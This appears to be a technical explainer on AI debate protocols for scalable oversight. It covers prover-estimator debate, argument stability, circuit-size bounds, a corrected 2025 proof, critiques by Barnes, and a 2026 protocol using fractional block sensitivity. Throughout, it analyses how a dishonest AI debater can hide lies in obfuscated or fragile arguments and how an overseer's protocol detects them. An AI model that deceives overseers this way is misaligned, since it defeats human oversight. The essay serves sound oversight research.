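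A second difficulty is that some subclaims will be easy for Alice and others will be out of reach for both debaters, and the rules can't depend on knowing which are which. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want an honest debater to win without writing out the whole argument when the subclaims are easy, and a dishonest one to gain nothing by turning an easy question into hard subclaims. If Bob had to answer the subclaims correctly, the computation he needed would depend on how hard they are, whereas the computation needed to match Alice's ability to find his errors depends on Alice.

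Efficiency also affects who wins in training. Brown-Cohen and Irving write that in the old recursive debate, an honest debater might need exponentially more computation than a dishonest opponent. Developers usually train both sides from the same or similar models, so a dishonest debater with that advantage would collect the rewards. To prevent this, Bob has to be able to keep up with his opponent, but he doesn't have to be fast in absolute terms.

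The definition also fits the proof. Bob's circuit improves his probabilities through a list of corrections, and for each one it works out how Alice would respond to his current probabilities. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe this as playing Alice against herself. The calculation uses her answers, so it is natural to count the calls to her. The proof doesn't depend on how her strategy works internally, so it applies equally well to a simple program and to a model that nobody understands.

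### The earlier model with two oracles

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* had described limited debaters differently, by adding an AI oracle to the one for human judgment. The AI oracle represents the rules of thumb that a debating AI has picked up in training, and both debaters can use it. Either oracle can answer yes, no or "I don't know". The AI oracle agrees with the human one wherever the human one has an answer, and also answers some questions that people can't.

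The model has to link the AI oracle to human judgment, since otherwise humans could never check the oracle's answers. It assumes that a program using only human answers can reproduce any single answer from the AI oracle, using resources that depend on the length of the question. The fully recursive version has a sequence of oracles that starts with human judgment, and a program can reproduce each later oracle's answers by querying the one before it.

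In this model, Alice makes an obfuscated argument by writing yes or no where the AI oracle would answer "I don't know", and getting exactly one of those answers wrong. Bob can consult the same oracle, but its answers don't help him find the wrong one.

The two-oracle model defines precisely what it means for a debater to know something, and it shows that shared knowledge doesn't protect Bob. But it allows only three answers, so it can't represent partial knowledge. For example, a debater may know that exactly one of 64 candidates is a factor, but the oracle would still answer "I don't know" to a question about any one of them.

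Prover-estimator debate lets Bob express that knowledge as probabilities, and Alice's own strategy replaces the AI oracle. Irving wrote in the comments on the 2025 post that the paper's set of strategies represents the heuristics the two debaters share. Bob now only needs to predict what Alice will do, whereas the earlier idea of trapdoor questions required him to show that she didn't know something she claimed to know.

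### Alice has to commit first

A Bob built from calls to Alice is a Bob built for one particular Alice. In the previous section's example with two questions, he could say 0.7 for both as long as Alice couldn't tell them apart. A new Alice who can will bet that 0.7 is too low on the question that comes up three times in four, where the answer is yes, and gain 0.3. On the other, where the answer is no, she bets that it is too high and gains 0.7. Her average gain is

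0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.4,

and Bob has to revise his probabilities.

The proof doesn't give Bob a single small circuit that works against every possible Alice. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue, so each Alice presents Bob with her own collection of situations, and his probabilities have to be accurate on average over that collection. If the collection of questions were fixed, the lemma would let Bob prepare for every Alice at once, because its limit on the number of corrections doesn't depend on the number of tests.

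This is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues state their training result as a Stackelberg equilibrium, a solution of a game in which the leader, here Alice, commits first and the follower, Bob, gives his best response. The definition allows a small error α. Bob's reply to every possible Alice must earn him a payoff within α of his best possible, and Alice's choice must earn her a payoff within α of the best she could get given those replies.

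Their Theorem 6.2 shows that in every such equilibrium Alice answers more than a share 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. The theorem assumes that α is below ε/ρ^(d+1), where ρ is the stability of the argument and d is its depth, and that Bob has a circuit large enough for a slack of η = ε/ρ^(d+1). It also assumes that Alice's class of strategies can answer all the subclaims and that the argument is stable, though each of these two conditions may fail on a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions.

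The proof compares two payoffs:

1. Suppose Alice is wrong on a share γ of the questions. Some Bob can hold her average payoff to (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1) + η. Her actual opponent does at most α worse than that Bob.
2. If she switched to the honest strategy, she would average at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob replied.
3. In equilibrium, the switch can't gain her more than α. Combining the three facts gives γ ≤ 2ε + ηρ^(d+1) + 2αρ^(d+1), which is below 5ε.

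Two of the five parts come from questions on which the honest strategy may fail, one comes from the slack in Bob's probabilities, and two come from imperfect play.

The condition on exceptional questions is strict because an honest Alice earns only 1/ρ^(d+1) on an ordinary question but could lose about a whole point on one where her argument is unstable. In the factoring example, with ρ = 4 and d = 3, the ordinary reward is 1/256, so a total loss on one question in 256 would cancel her reward from the others. Guaranteeing more than 95 per cent correct answers requires ε = 0.01, so each condition may fail on at most one question in 25,600.

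*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* objects that Stackelberg equilibria are much harder to train for than dominant strategies, which are best whatever the other player does. The objection seems right for a Bob of this kind, since any improvement in Alice can make his probabilities outdated.

### What the circuit already contains

A circuit can have information built into it that no algorithm computed. The theorem allows a different Bob for each question length, distribution of questions and Alice, each with his own list of corrections built in.

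An unrestricted circuit could store the answer to every question, which would make the definition worthless. The size limit prevents that. Against a fixed Alice, the soundness proof uses only two tests in each round, one for her reward and one for her choice of subclaim. Each correction therefore needs about two bits, one to identify the test and one to indicate whether to add or subtract. The debate with four subclaims, three levels and a slack of 0.0001 allowed up to 96 billion corrections in a round, or about 24 gigabytes of advice. That is far too little to store an answer for each of the 2^1,000 possible 1,000-bit questions. The list of corrections instead records how Alice's bets correlate with Bob's errors on average.

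*Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* also measures efficiency by the computation needed to evaluate a predictor that may call the tests, not by the difficulty of finding that predictor. If the true function is one of the tests, evaluation is trivial because a single call gives the answer, but finding out which test to call may still be hard. Bob could be in the same position, since "believe Alice" is a very short strategy and a very good one when she is honest, but he has to know that she is honest.

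In the comments on the 2025 post, Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, asked Beth Barnes whether her worry about the result was that the mere existence of small circuits for Bob might be too weak to matter in practice. That worry is reasonable, though there is some evidence from ordinary machine learning that training can find predictors of this kind. Dwork and Tankala cite a 2024 result that minimising squared error over neural networks of a given size automatically produces predictions that pass a closely related set of tests, except at a limited number of sizes. But measuring squared error requires the true outcomes, and in a debate the only outside check on Bob's probabilities is one human judgment at the bottom.

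Training doesn't have to reproduce the proof's list. Bob needs to keep Alice's average payoff low, and that payoff can be estimated by running debates. His best available reply is at least as good as the one in the theorem, even if his probabilities fail some tests.

### What it takes to call Alice

In the theorem, Alice's strategy is a function of only the question and the messages exchanged so far, so she has no private memory. Bob's circuit can make her repeat any computation from an earlier round by giving a copy of her the same inputs. It can also try inputs that never came up, such as probabilities Bob is considering but hasn't announced.

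A language model fits this description only if Bob's copy has everything that affects Alice's behaviour. Suppose Alice wrote some code earlier and her context still contains notes about a bug she left in it. A fresh copy without those notes would not know where to steer the debate, so Bob would set his probabilities too high where she plans to attack them. Irving's suggestion of giving Bob access to Alice's reasoning or context covers this case. Without any access to Alice, Bob can't run the strategy in the theorem, because its circuit has to query her.

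Query access to Alice doesn't by itself make the two debaters equal in computation, either. In the theorem, Bob calls Alice many times for each set of probabilities he gives. A single pass through a network the same size as Alice's uses much less computation than that, and may not be enough.

### What the size bound amounts to

The theorem limits Bob's circuit, up to a constant factor, to

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²

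gates, where q is the number of subclaims at each level and n is the length of the question in bits. The pieces have different origins:

| Factor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| n · q | The gates in one test, of which q are calls to Alice |
| 2^(3q) | Bob's distribution over 2^q combinations of answers, which affects both the number of corrections and the cost of each |
| d²/η² | The accuracy δ required in each round, which is about η/(2d) and enters the bound as 1/δ² |

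Bob has to produce probabilities in each of d rounds, so a whole debate takes up to q · 2^(3q) · n · d³/η² queries to strategies in 𝒜. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with the number of queries that doubly-efficient debate needs to write out the full argument.

For a fixed η this looks cheap, since the cost is close to proportional to n. But η has to stay well below the honest reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), so it shrinks as debates get deeper. Inserting η = ε/ρ^(d+1) from Theorem 6.2 turns the bound for one debate into

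q · 2^(3q) · n · d³ · ρ^(2d+2) / ε².

The bound now grows with depth d like ρ^(2d), while the full tree of subclaims grows like q^d, so the bound can fall below the tree's size only if ρ² is less than q.

This example uses q = 3, ρ = 3/2, n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1. The majority of three subclaims has a stability of 3/2 when all three answers agree. The figures below are calculated from the published bound with its hidden constant set to 1, so they are not estimates of the resources a real Bob would need.

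| Depth d | Bound for one debate | Questions at the bottom of the full tree, 3^d |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 3.1 × 10^19 | 3.5 × 10^9 |
| 50 | 1.8 × 10^31 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| 100 | 5.7 × 10^49 | 5.2 × 10^47 |
| 118 | 2.05 × 10^56 | 2.00 × 10^56 |
| 119 | 4.7 × 10^56 | 6.0 × 10^56 |

The bound drops below the full tree between depths 118 and 119, at about 2 × 10^56 steps. A computer that had performed 10^18 steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36. At depth 118, Theorem 6.2 also applies only if its two conditions fail on no more than about one question in 10^22. With ε = 0.1, Alice is guaranteed only to be right more than half the time, which is hardly better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Lowering ε to 0.01 raises the guarantee to 95 per cent, but then the bound doesn't drop below the full tree until between depths 135 and 136.

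Other values of ρ and q don't make the comparison favorable. If one of the three subclaims disagrees with the other two, ρ is 2 for the majority rule, so ρ² is 4 and the bound never falls below the size of the tree. For the factoring argument, ρ and q are both 4, and the gap widens at every level. Claims with more subclaims allow a larger gap between ρ² and q, but they also increase 2^(3q). With ρ = 4, for instance, Bob needs at least 17 subclaims before ρ² is below q, and 2^(3q) is then about 2 × 10^15. For unanimous majorities of five and seven, the bound falls below the size of the tree at depths 63 and 50, where the trees have about 10^44 and 2 × 10^42 questions at the bottom.

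The condition ρ² < q isn't quite sufficient even for very long questions. In the usual setting, the full argument has n^c steps for some fixed c, so the depth grows as log n. With q = 3 and ρ = 3/2, the bound grows like n^(1 + 0.74c), apart from logarithmic factors. For large n, this is smaller than n^c only if c is above about 3.8, so the bound gives no improvement when the argument's length grows as the square or cube of the question's length.

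Training also needs on the order of ρ^d debates. At ρ^(2d) per debate, the total computation grows like ρ^(3d). Even for a unanimous majority of three, where ρ = 3/2, this count gives 3.375^d, which is more than the 3^d needed to write out the full tree.

Some of this is probably loose analysis, though not the part that matters most. *On the Complexity of Simulating Auxiliary Input* (Chen, Chung and Liao, 2018) studies a closely related problem, in which a simulator has to produce ℓ bits that a class of tests can't distinguish from the real ones. It builds a simulator about 2^ℓ/ε² times as complex as the tests, up to logarithmic factors. It also proves the lower bound that Dwork and Tankala cite, which in full includes the factor 2^ℓ as well as 1/ε² and applies to black-box simulators that satisfy a mild further restriction. If ℓ corresponds to the q answers about subclaims, Bob's factor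 of 2^(3q) might come down to roughly 2^q, but the division by the square of the allowed error, which produces ρ^(2d), would remain.

Counting only the calls to Alice removes n from the bound. If the factor is also 2^q, then with q = 3, ρ = 3/2 and ε = 0.1, the bound falls below the size of the full tree at depth 75, where the tree has 6 × 10^35 questions at the bottom. This sharper count saves an enormous number of steps, but the bound is still smaller than the full tree only for debates far too large to run.

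The bound is therefore asymptotic. It shows that Bob's computation can grow more slowly than the full argument when that argument is long and stable enough, but it isn't a practical estimate of how much computation he needs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, which is accurate in the sense that the ratio doesn't depend on how hard her subclaims are. But the ratio is 10^15 at depth 10, so "comparable" understates the difference.

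It is also an upper bound that covers every possible Alice, and a particular one may be much easier to handle. Against an Alice who can only guess where the factor is, Bob needs a primality test and some division, and he never has to query her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether there are matching lower bounds on the size of Bob's circuit for constant ρ, so nobody yet knows how much of the circuit's size the problem requires and how much comes from this method of solving it.

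## Stability: what an honest prover must supply

An honest Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and still earn almost nothing, because Bob can always lie about the conclusion and hide the lie as small errors across the subclaims. The stability ρ of an argument measures how small those errors can be.

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the conclusion's error to be at most ρε for every joint distribution of answers in which each subclaim, taken alone, is wrong with probability at most ε.

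### Drug studies and chains of steps

In their example, the claim is that a drug works, and it counts as true if most of the studies support it. Suppose two thirds of them do, say 40 out of 60. At least 10 of those 40 would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, since only then would 30 or fewer remain, which is not a majority. If each is wrong with probability at most 5 per cent, the average number of errors among the 40 is at most 2. The probability of 10 or more errors is then at most 2/10, so the conclusion is wrong with probability at most 20 per cent. That is four times 5 per cent, so ρ = 4.

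Bob can reach this limit. He says the drug has a 20 per cent chance of not working, and that if it doesn't work, a random 10 of the 40 studies are wrong. Each study therefore has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong (0.2 × 10/40). If the errors were independent, 10 or more would occur only about once in 48,000 cases. The definition has to cover correlated errors because Bob may state any joint distribution.

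By contrast, when an argument needs all n of its steps to hold, Bob can say that exactly one is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. He then gives each step only a 1/n probability of being wrong but rejects the conclusion outright, so ρ = n.

ρ depends on the true answers as well as the combining rule. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives the example of a majority vote over 99 papers, 50 of which support a claim. One error among those 50 is enough to flip the outcome.

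| Argument | Errors that overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 60 studies support the claim | 10 of the 40 | 4 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 of the 50 | 50 |
| All 1,000 steps of a proof hold | 1 of the 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One known step of a 1,000-step proof fails | That one | 1 |

The last two rows concern the same kind of proof. Defending it is as fragile as an argument of that length can be, but refuting it with a single known flaw is perfectly stable.

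Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the requirement to sensitivity analysis in a scientific meta-analysis, where researchers drop one study at a time and see whether the overall result changes. The requirement seems fair for questions that rest on human judgment, because a conclusion that depends on 1,000 separate judgments all being right deserves some suspicion even if nobody is lying.

### Why honesty pays

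An honest Alice answers the question correctly, bets in the direction of the truth in every round, and always moves to the subclaim where Bob's probability is furthest from the truth. Let e_k be the gap between Bob's probability p_k and the true answer in round k. As before, r = 1/ρ.

- **Opening.** The random bit matches her answer with probability 1 − e_d, so she averages r^(d+1) · (1 − e_d).
- **Round k, from d down to 1.** If Bob's new distribution implied the true answer to the claim, she would gain r^k · e_k. By stability, it implies the wrong answer with probability at most ρ times his largest error on a subclaim. That largest error is e_(k−1), because Alice goes there next. She therefore averages at least r^k · (e_k − ρ · e_(k−1)).
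- **Round 0.** The person gives the true answer, and she gains e_0.

Since r^k · ρ = r^(k−1), the bound for round k is the same as r^k · e_k − r^(k−1) · e_(k−1). When we add these up from k = d to k = 1, each subtracted term cancels the first term of the next round, which leaves r^d · e_d − e_0. Round 0 puts the e_0 back. With the opening reward, her total is at least

r^(d+1) · (1 − e_d) + r^d · e_d = r^(d+1) + (r^d − r^(d+1)) · e_d ≥ r^(d+1).

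This is the completeness bound of 1/ρ^(d+1). The last step holds because r is at most 1.

The line printed in the paper uses the opposite sign convention and numbers the errors one higher. Its sum starts with ε₀, but both the index and the sign seem to be wrong, and the term should be −ε₁. With that change, the sum telescopes to (r^(d+1) − r^d) · ε_(d+1), which is never positive, so the result still holds.

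Here is the sum with ρ = 4 and two levels, when the drug works and Alice says so. In round 2 the claim is about the drug, in round 1 it is about one of the studies, and in round 0 a person judges a detail of that study.

| What Bob does | His errors: drug, study, detail | Opening | Round 2 | Round 1 | Round 0 | Alice's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 0, 0, 0 | 0.0156 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0156 |
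| Lies at first, half retreats in round 1 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.02 | 0.0031 | 0 | 0.0300 | 0.0200 | 0.0531 |
| Starts close to the truth, then adds doubt | 0.1, 0.1, 0.025 | 0.0141 | −0.0188 | 0 | 0.0250 | 0.0203 |

In the last row, Bob first gives the drug a probability of 0.9, then gives a distribution over the studies that implies only 0.6. Alice had bet that 0.9 was too low, so she loses 0.3 × 1/16. But to lower the probability that much, Bob had to be wrong by at least 0.1 about some study. Alice follows that error down to round 0, where the multiplier is 16 times larger, and wins back more than she lost, so Bob does best by telling the truth from the start.

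### The mistake in the 2025 preprint

The June 2025 preprint by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras used the probability of each subclaim conditional on the answers already drawn, where the argument needed the marginal probability, that of the subclaim alone. That version called an argument stable if the conclusion moved by less than ρε, with ρ below 1, whenever all these conditional probabilities were within a fixed ε of the truth.

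"All" meant "after every possible list of earlier answers". But the trusted source draws only one list per debate, and the honest Alice in the 2025 proof looked for Bob's largest error only on that list.

Take ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1/2. The drug argument meets the old definition, since errors whose probability stays below 0.1 whatever came before will rarely add up to ten. Now suppose Bob says that the first supporting study is wrong with probability 0.09 and that, if it is, all the other supporting studies are wrong too. In 91 per cent of debates the source draws the first study as sound, and Alice then finds no probability that is off by more than 0.09. By the old proof, Bob's distribution would be off by less than 0.05 on the drug conclusion, but it is off by 0.09. The corrected definition removes this gap by using marginal probabilities. Each supporting study is wrong with marginal probability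 0.09, and the definition allows the conclusion to be wrong with probability up to 4 × 0.09.

A dishonest Alice could also exploit the conditional probabilities. In the factoring argument with four intervals, Bob's conditional probabilities that an interval is free of factors were 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 0. In one debate out of four, the source draws the first three intervals as free, which leaves 0 for the fourth. The 2025 rules carried that 0 into the next round. But the random draws give no information about where the factor is, so the fourth interval is still free of factors with probability 3/4. An Alice who knows nothing about the factor could pick that interval and bet that 0 was too low. Alice would gain 3/4 on average if a person judged the claim next.

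| | June 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Bob states | Conditional probabilities, one subclaim at a time | One joint distribution |
| What carries over to the next round | The subclaim's probability given the answers drawn so far | The subclaim's probability taken alone |
| Stability | Errors below a fixed ε in every conditional probability move the conclusion by less than ρε, with ρ < 1 | Errors of at most ε in each subclaim taken alone make the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρε |
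| Reward ratio r | ε(1 − ρ)/4 | 1/ρ |

Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, the last three coauthors listed on the 2026 version, found and fixed the mistake. The fix also made the rewards easier to interpret. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1/2, the old ratio was 1/80 per level, and an honest Alice in a three-level debate could count on only about one part in 41 million.

### The true arguments that lose

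The soundness proof never uses stability, so a fragile argument for a false answer helps Alice no more than a stable one would. Requiring stability makes Alice's task harder when her answer is correct.

Suppose the designers set r = 1/4, and the only argument for a true theorem is a proof with 1,000 steps, all at one level. If Bob admits that the theorem is true, he pays the opening reward of 1/16. He can instead call it false and give each step a probability of 999/1,000. Those numbers are consistent with each other, so Alice collects only 1/1,000 when a person confirms one of the steps. Her payoff is then hard to distinguish from a bluffing prover's.

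The designers could lower r to 1/1,000 to suit this proof, but Alice's guaranteed reward would then be one in a million. Spreading a proof over more levels doesn't help either. If Alice halves a proof of about a million steps 20 times, ρ is only 2 at each level, but the reward is 1/2^21, or about one in two million. By contrast, a tree of evidence four levels deep, in which each claim rests on 60 subclaims in the way the drug claim does, has almost 13 million judgments at the bottom and gives a reward of 1/4^5, or about one in a thousand. However, using more subclaims per claim raises the bound on Bob's circuit, which contains the factor 2^(3q), or about 10^54 when q is 60.

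Prover-estimator debate therefore gives up some arguments, including long mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest writing such proofs in Lean, so that a computer can check every step. This works well for mathematics, but it doesn't help with a long chain of legal or engineering judgments, where each step depends on the last and only a person can judge whether it holds.

The 2025 preprint had a more general remedy, based on John von Neumann's method for building reliable circuits out of unreliable parts. Alice backs each human judgment with several independent pieces of evidence and takes a majority vote at every level. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the depth of the debate, and the protocol cannot check that they are independent. If they share a bias, the majority can be wrong, so safety under this remedy also depends on the evidence being independent.

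Under the corrected definition, voting doesn't make a chain of steps more stable. Suppose each of ten steps is backed by five votes, and Bob says that one step fails because three of its votes are wrong. Each vote is then wrong with probability 1/10 × 3/5 = 0.06, while the conclusion is certainly wrong, so ρ is about 17, compared with 10 without voting. Voting seemed to work in 2025 because the old definition didn't let Bob correlate his doubts.

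### Barnes's objection

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano had already concluded that debate could be trusted only where a random search would find a flaw in an incorrect argument. The argument had to be either small, or robust enough that it was correct unless it contained many flaws. Stability quantifies this robustness. Barnes and Christiano also believed that many important decisions have no justification that is small or robust enough.

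Beth Barnes returned to this in her comments on the 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving. When Jacob Pfau asked why she thought the result shouldn't much change views on obfuscation, she mainly answered that the protocol didn't solve the examples in the 2020 post, where honest arguments are long and depend on every step. She also found the words "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a bit misleading and believed the title would change in the next version, but the July 2026 version still has those words.

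Geoffrey Irving replied, "I agree with this!" The post had already said that the paper does not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. So the two sides agree about what the theorem proves, and Barnes objects to the impression the title might give.

She saw two ways the problem might still be manageable. First, it might seldom arise, perhaps because debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument for anything they know. The honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. But she thought counterexamples were easy to find, and mentioned Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without supervision. Second, a protocol might be able to recognise when the debaters would know which branch held a flaw if there was one. A judge could then trust a long, fragile argument because the other side did not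 object to it.

When asked for a claim that might have no stable argument, Barnes pointed out that the 2025 definition was very strict because it required the error in a conclusion to be smaller than the largest error among its parts. This ruled out any argument in which errors add up. The 2026 definition allows such arguments but penalizes every step, so her objection now applies to the penalty. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* strengthens the objection by proving that no protocol can avoid this penalty if it treats human judgment as a black box.

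Irving added that a stable argument also needs a prover who can answer its subclaims. One could always rewrite a problem as polynomials over a finite field, much as the proof of IP = PSPACE does, and get plenty of redundant evidence. The argument would be stable, but Alice might not know whether its subclaims were true.

Only experiments can show how often real questions have stable arguments. Irving thought the follow-up experiments on scalable oversight had been too underpowered to detect obfuscation, and said his team hoped to run more debates with human participants and build datasets that test for it. Jacob Pfau proposed a test in which two debaters argue about whether a textbook proof, which they can see but the judge cannot, uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue that the textbook proof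 is more natural. Pfau found it unclear what independent evidence of naturalness would look like.

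## The October 2026 protocol that needs no indistinguishability

In prover-estimator debate, Bob states how likely each subclaim is, and Alice then chooses where to attack, so she can use everything she knows against his estimates. Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun, Lijie Chen and Jonah Brown-Cohen, who all coauthored the July 2026 version of that protocol, reversed the order in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice now commits to an answer for every subclaim before Bob picks one of the subclaims at random. Bob states no probabilities, so Alice has no estimates to compare with the truth. The new protocol covers the same stable arguments, but its guarantee holds for every question and against debaters with unlimited computation.

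### Measuring how fragile an argument is

The protocol relies on a number called fractional block sensitivity. Take a claim with q subclaims, a combining rule, and a list of answers to the subclaims. A set B of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing all the answers in B, and no others, reverses the conclusion. Now give each sensitive block a weight w_B of at least 0, so that the blocks containing any one subclaim weigh at most 1 together. Fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that this allows:

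maximise Σ w_B, subject to Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the blocks B that contain i, for every subclaim i.

If the weights had to be 0 or 1, the total would be the largest number of non-overlapping sensitive blocks, an older measure called block sensitivity. Kulkarni and Tal (2013), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, credit the fractional version to Tal and, independently, to Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan.

A maximisation of this kind, called a linear program, has a partner called its dual, with the same optimal value. The dual here puts weights t_i on the subclaims instead of the blocks:

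minimise Σ t_i, subject to t_i ≥ 0 and Σ t_i ≥ 1 over the subclaims i in B, for every sensitive block B.

The original program describes the best way to hide an error, and the dual describes the best way to look for one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the optimal value is the stability ρ. Suppose a lying Bob in prover-estimator debate says that, with probability ε · w_B, exactly the answers in B are wrong. By his account, each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, and the conclusion is wrong with probability ε · Σ w_B. Bob therefore makes the conclusion as doubtful as possible by maximising the total weight.

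Suppose a claim has nine subclaims and is true if at least five of them are. Alice says that six are true. At least two of the six would have to be false to overturn the conclusion, so a weight of 1/2 on each of them satisfies the dual, for a total of 3. The total can't be smaller, because the six split into three separate pairs, and each pair is a sensitive block that needs a total weight of at least 1. So ρ = 3. If Alice says that only five are true, one error is enough to overturn the conclusion, so each of the five needs a weight of 1 and ρ = 5. If the rule instead requires all nine to be true, ρ = 9.

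The weights can differ. Suppose a bridge counts as safe if its design is sound and it passed at least two of three load tests, and Alice says that all four subclaims are true. The dual gives the design a weight of 1 and each test 1/2, so ρ = 2.5. Dividing each weight by 2.5 gives Bob's chance of picking that subclaim, which is 40 per cent for the design and 20 per cent for each test. If the bridge isn't safe, either the design claim is false or at least two of the test claims are. Either way, Bob picks a false claim at least 40 per cent of the time. If he chose evenly among the four, he would catch a lie about the design only 25 per cent of the time.

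Aaronson had studied almost the same task in *Quantum Certificate Complexity*. A checker is given a claimed copy of a hidden string and may read a few bits of the real one. The checker must always accept a correct copy, and must reject at least half the time if a given function has different values on the two strings. Kulkarni and Tal note that the number of bits the checker must read is the fractional block sensitivity, up to a constant factor. In debate, Alice's list of answers is the claimed string. Bob can't look up the real answers, so each reading becomes another round of debate.

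### The rules

Everyone agrees beforehand on the combining rule, the depth d and a limit ρ on sensitivity. Alice then answers the question yes or no, and each round goes as follows:

1. Alice breaks the current claim into q subclaims and commits to an answer for each. She loses at once if these answers don't combine to the answer she is defending.
2. Bob works out the fractional block sensitivity of the rule at her answers. If it exceeds ρ, she loses.
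3. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the dual weights. Alice has to defend the answer she gave for it in the next round.

After d rounds, a person answers the last question, and Alice wins if the person agrees with her. As in prover-estimator debate, the combining rule must also reject invalid decompositions.

Bob measures sensitivity at the answers Alice gave, so he doesn't need to know whether they are right. The definition of stability uses the true answers instead, but the two are the same when Alice is honest.

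A dishonest Bob might object to a stable argument, so the judge can ask him to support the objection with block weights that total more than ρ. The judge then checks that each block reverses the conclusion and that no subclaim carries a total weight above 1. By a standard fact about linear programs, Bob never needs more than q blocks. If a proof has nine necessary steps and the limit ρ is 3, he can name any four steps, since an error in any one of them would invalidate the proof.

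### Why Bob catches a lie with probability at least ρ^(−d)

An honest Alice who has a stable argument and can answer its subclaims always wins, whatever Bob does, because she passes every check and the person at the end agrees with her. She only has to work along a single path through the tree. With nine subclaims per claim and three levels, she gives 27 answers, while the tree has 729 questions at the bottom.

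Now suppose that her answer to the current claim is wrong.

1. Her answers to the subclaims combine to that wrong answer, or she would already have lost. The true answers combine to the right one.
2. Let B be the set of subclaims she answered wrongly. Reversing her answers in B gives the true answers and so reverses the conclusion. B is therefore a sensitive block.
3. The dual weights in B add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a subclaim in B with probability at least 1/ρ.
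4. If he does, Alice is again defending a wrong answer, one level further down.

Over d levels, she loses with probability at least ρ^(−d), either by failing a check or by reaching the bottom with a wrong answer.

The proof doesn't depend on whether Alice or Bob knows where the false subclaim is. In the 2018 debate, Bob had to know, which is why he could lose to obfuscated arguments. In this protocol, he only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims. Alice may know where her lies are, but she has already committed to her answers and can't influence where he looks. She also must not be able to predict where he will look, or she could put her lies elsewhere.

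This table applies the bound to a three-level debate in which every claim has nine subclaims and Alice's answers follow the same pattern throughout:

| Rule and Alice's answers | ρ | Weight on each subclaim she calls true | Least chance of catching a lie at depth 3 | Debates needed to catch it with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, nine called true | 1.8 | 1/5 | 125/729 (17%) | 25 |
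| Majority, six called true | 3 | 1/2 | 1/27 (3.7%) | 123 |
| Majority, five called true | 5 | 1 | 1/125 (0.8%) | 574 |
| All nine must be true | 9 | 1 | 1/729 (0.14%) | 3,355 |

A bigger lie is easier to catch because it requires more false answers. If only four of the nine subclaims are true, Alice must give five false answers to claim that all nine are true, but only one to claim that a bare majority are.

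A single debate is weak evidence, since a dishonest Alice in the second row can win 96 per cent of the time. But an honest Alice never loses, so one loss in a series of debates is enough to reject her answer. Li and colleagues show that on the order of ρ^d · log n debates are enough to detect a wrong answer to a question of length n with probability close to 1.

A liar will make her argument as fragile as the rules allow, so the limit the designers choose matters more than how stable honest arguments usually are. Raising the limit from 3 to 5 lets honest provers win with five supporting subclaims out of nine, but it lowers the guaranteed chance of catching a lie at depth 3 from 1/27 to 1/125 on every question.

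When a true conclusion has thin support, a low limit gives Alice a reason to give the right answer but exaggerate the evidence for it. Suppose the limit is 3, people judge the nine subclaims directly, and exactly five are true. If Alice reports this honestly, she loses at once. If she says that six are true, Bob finds the false one only one time in six. She would do worse by denying the conclusion. She would then have to call at least six subclaims false when only four are, and Bob would catch her one time in three. The theorem's guarantee for an honest Alice covers only questions with a sufficiently stable argument.

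In the factoring argument with 64 candidates, Bob can run a primality test and know from the start that Alice is wrong, but the rules give him no way to use that knowledge. With a limit below 4, Alice loses immediately, but she would also lose if her number really were prime. With a limit of 4, Bob picks intervals with equal probability and needs 293 debates to catch her with 99 per cent probability.

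### How it compares with prover-estimator debate

| | Prover-estimator debate | October 2026 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee against false answers | On average over a distribution of questions | For every question |
| Equilibrium | Stackelberg, with Alice committing first | Dominant strategies |
| Dishonest Alice | A strategy from a fixed class | Unlimited |
| Dishonest Bob | Unlimited | Unlimited |
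| What an honest Bob has to compute | Probabilities that this Alice can't tell from the truth | Weights that depend on the rule and her answers |
| Cost of a large q | A factor of 2^(3q) in the bound on his circuit | Up to 2^q − 1 constraints, but a simple formula for votes |
| Debates needed | Order ρ^d for a useful training signal | Order ρ^d · log n for a nearly certain verdict |

The October theorem shows that stable arguments don't need the average-case analysis that Brown-Cohen and colleagues believed was necessary in July. The result matters most when an adversary chooses the questions, because Alice now risks losing at least ρ^(−d) of her debates on each question she answers wrongly.

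Li and colleagues describe honest play as a dominant strategy for both debaters. This is exactly true for an Alice with a suitable argument, because honest play wins with certainty. For Bob it is only approximately true, and only over many debates. In a single debate, a Bob who knew where the lie was would do better by picking it than by picking at random. If the debates continue until random picking catches almost every false answer, knowing where the lie is helps him very little.

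Bob's method doesn't depend on Alice's strategy, which should make training simpler. For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several training updates for Bob after each one for Alice. In the new protocol, an ordinary computer program could play Bob without any training.

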